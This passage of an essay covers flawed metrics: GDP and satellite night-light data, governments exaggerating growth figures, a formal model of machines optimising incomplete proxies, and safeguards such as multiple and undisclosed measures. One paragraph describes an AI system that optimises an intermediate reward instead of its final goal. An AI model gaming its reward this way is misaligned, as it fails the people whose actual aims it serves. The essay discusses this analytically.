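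Night-time light is an imperfect measure of GDP, however. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) shows that the relationship between the two varies with the period, the satellite and the size of the area. In the United States, light is declining while GDP grows. The satellites now pass over at about 1.30 or 3 a.m., long after most restaurants have closed. When Gibson and colleagues reanalysed the data from the best-known study in the field, changes in light explained 21% of the changes in GDP within countries, compared with the 77% first reported.

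Random noise of this kind would not by itself produce Martinez's result. The errors would have to differ between autocracies and democracies, which is possible. In China, the same increase in light goes with more GDP growth in cities than in the countryside, so an autocracy that grew mainly in its cities could appear to overstate its growth even if its figures were accurate. Martinez tested for differences in urbanisation, industry and access to electricity, and the gap between autocracies and democracies remained.

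The 35% is also an average over very different governments. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, criticise treating autocracies as one group, since some have working institutions and others depend on one person or a small elite. Martinez considers China a case of substantial exaggeration, although he cites other studies that found no manipulation or concluded that official figures were too low. His study is good evidence that growth figures are less reliable where nobody can challenge them, but it doesn't justify cutting any particular country's growth rate by a quarter.

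Elections alone don't guarantee honest figures. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greece's debt figures in 2009 and Argentina's inflation figures in 2014. Governments may have avoided manipulating night-time light mostly because nobody judged them by it. If lenders used it to set interest rates, a finance minister could raise the reading by ordering street lamps left on.

### An accurate measure that leaves something out

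Nobody falsifies anything in the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use to study incomplete measures. A person wants several things and gives a machine a measure that covers only some of them. The main assumptions are:

- More of each thing is better, but limited resources mean that people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything.
- The measure rises with the things it includes, ignores the rest and never changes.
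- The machine keeps raising the measure towards its highest possible value.
- Any world far enough from the present one, in any direction, is either impossible or very bad.

Stated exactly, the last assumption is that for any level of welfare u, the set of possible worlds with welfare of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. This often holds when each thing matters less the more of it people have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the machine then eventually pushes welfare below any given level, if at least one omitted thing can fall low enough.

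Suppose a country divides 100 units of resources between market output (a) and unpaid care for children and old people (b). Its welfare is ln a + ln b. The country starts with 20 units of output and 80 of care, and its government measures output but not care.

| Output (measured) | Care (omitted) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
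| 99.999 | 0.001 | −2.30 |

At first the policy works, which could convince everyone that output is a good measure. After the halfway point, more output makes people worse off. Because welfare depends on logarithms, each halving of care subtracts the same 0.69 from welfare, however little care is left. Output can never exceed 100, so it can't keep offsetting these losses, and welfare has no lower limit.

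If welfare were a + b, the fourth assumption would fail, so every row would score 100 and the country would lose nothing. The example also keeps resources fixed, which is unrealistic when technology is advancing. If AI raised the total to 1,000, the country could have 980 units of output and 20 of care, with a welfare of 9.88. But growth only delays the damage, because welfare would still fall to about zero if care shrank to 0.001 units.

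Adding items to a measure can backfire if they are only means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a useful intermediate step can make an AI system stay at that step instead of pursuing the final goal. If curing a disease earned 100 points but took 50 years, it would average two points a year. If owning a well-equipped laboratory earned five points a year, a system that maximised its average score would keep the laboratory and never look for the cure. This is one reason to prefer the UN expert group's rule of measuring outcomes.

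Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the machine leave everything the measure omits as it is, which is difficult when nobody has a list of those things. The other is to update the measure regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This works if the machine does not waste resources and the world changes slowly enough for people to react.

Late statistics can therefore do harm. If output in the example rises by 10 units a year, the government should stop pursuing it after three years, when output and care are equal. If its figures are one year late, it stops at 60 units of output and 40 of care, and welfare is 7.78. A four-year delay means it stops at 90 and 10, and welfare falls to 6.80, lower than before the policy began. Several indicators on the UN group's dashboard arrive two to four years late.

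### Does progress harm whatever its definition omits?

The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on global risks, argues that whatever a definition of progress leaves out is "often harmed in its pursuit". In 1921, for example, the chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Cars ran better and used less fuel, but lead damages the brain, especially in children. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that humanity lost nearly a billion IQ points through exposure to lead from this invention. The last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021.

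This case supports the claim but isn't quite an example of the theorem. Midgley's employer, General Motors, did not have to take resources away from children's health to make engines quieter. The harm was a side effect, and a safer additive might have avoided it. The theorem also states when harm is certain, whereas the Consilience Project writes "often" without counting how often. Its other examples include asbestos, thalidomide and the pesticide DDT, all inventions that went badly wrong. A fair count would also include things that improved even though the measure omitted them. Infant mortality, for instance, isn't part of GDP but is generally lower in richer countries.

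Things left out of a measure are therefore not always harmed. Harm is more likely when they compete with the measured things for resources, or when damaging them is the easiest way to raise the measure. The Consilience Project would count a change as progress only if people have identified and dealt with its side effects as far as they reasonably can. That is a sensible aim, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that nobody can list everything that matters. If they are right, safeguards have to work even when the list is incomplete.

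### Safeguards and their costs

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reviews the usual safeguards. One is to use several measures, since a trick that raises one may lower another. If a government judges schools half on reading and half on arithmetic, it gives science, art and sport no weight. Even a crude count of hours spent on art would reduce the pressure to cut it. But adding tests doesn't help if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way, and every test takes time away from teaching. A dashboard of national statistics has a similar weakness if one ministry supplies all the data.

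People also find it harder to game a measure they don't know. A government could announce its general goals, prepare twenty measures and draw five by lot at the end of the year. Manheim warns that secrets leak when officials use the same measure repeatedly, that people resent hidden rules and that feedback comes too late to learn from. Citizens would also have reason to object if a government chose its measures after seeing the results, because it could pick flattering ones. A lottery with published rules would prevent that. Undisclosed measures seem better suited to testing AI models than to judging governments, because developers can train a model on any published test.

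For national statistics, independent offices and outside audits look more promising. In Martinez's data, the exaggeration was absent from the parts of GDP that outsiders could check. It was also absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing economic data, though governments with honest figures may have been more willing to join. Ordinary revisions did not remove the exaggeration. A legally independent office may still depend on ministries for its raw data, so giving outsiders a separate record to compare probably matters more than the office's legal status. However, separate surveys and audits cost money.

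Governments can set a minimum instead of a target. In the example above, a rule that care may not fall below 20 units would keep welfare at or above its starting level of 7.38, however hard officials pushed output. Manheim points out that limits can turn into targets. After regulators capped the hours of airline crews, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A temperature limit likewise gives countries little reason to do better than it requires. A minimum also protects only what somebody has thought of and can measure.

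The public may notice what experts leave out. Britain's Office for National Statistics received about 34,000 contributions to a national debate in 2010 and 2011 before it chose its first well-being indicators. In 2015 the German government held around 200 local discussions about what makes a good life, which helped it select 46 indicators. People who attend such meetings are not typical, and in both countries officials made the final choice. Manheim adds that structured discussion is slow and expensive, and that a compromise between conflicting goals can produce a measure that serves none of them. The dispute over a headline number for the UN dashboard shows how hard agreement can be. Deliberation also doesn't stop officials from gaming the indicators afterwards.

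### Why refusing to measure is no escape

Manheim cites the historian Jerry Muller, a critic of "metric fixation", who thinks it is sometimes best not to measure at all. Manheim agrees that a bad measure can be worse than none, particularly where people already want to do the work well and a crude reward would distract them.

Dropping one measure leaves the others in use. If a government stops tracking loneliness but still tracks output, officials judged on output have no reason to consider loneliness. In the example with two goods, care collapsed because nobody measured it. Most unpaid housework, which Kuznets left out in 1934, is still missing from GDP. Abolishing every measure would at least treat all goals alike, but ministers would still have to divide up a budget, and they would rely more on anecdotes and lobbyists to do it.

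Manheim prefers to use many measures for diagnosis instead of reward. A noise from a car engine rarely shows what is broken, but it is a reason to have the engine checked. Similarly, a rise in loneliness could lead to an investigation without any official losing a bonus.

It can be hard to limit a measure to diagnosis. British schools adopted a short reading test for six-year-olds, and the government soon used it to judge teachers and schools. Researchers have found the test useful for identifying children who need help. A government could promise not to tie budgets or salaries to a new indicator, but a later government could break that promise.
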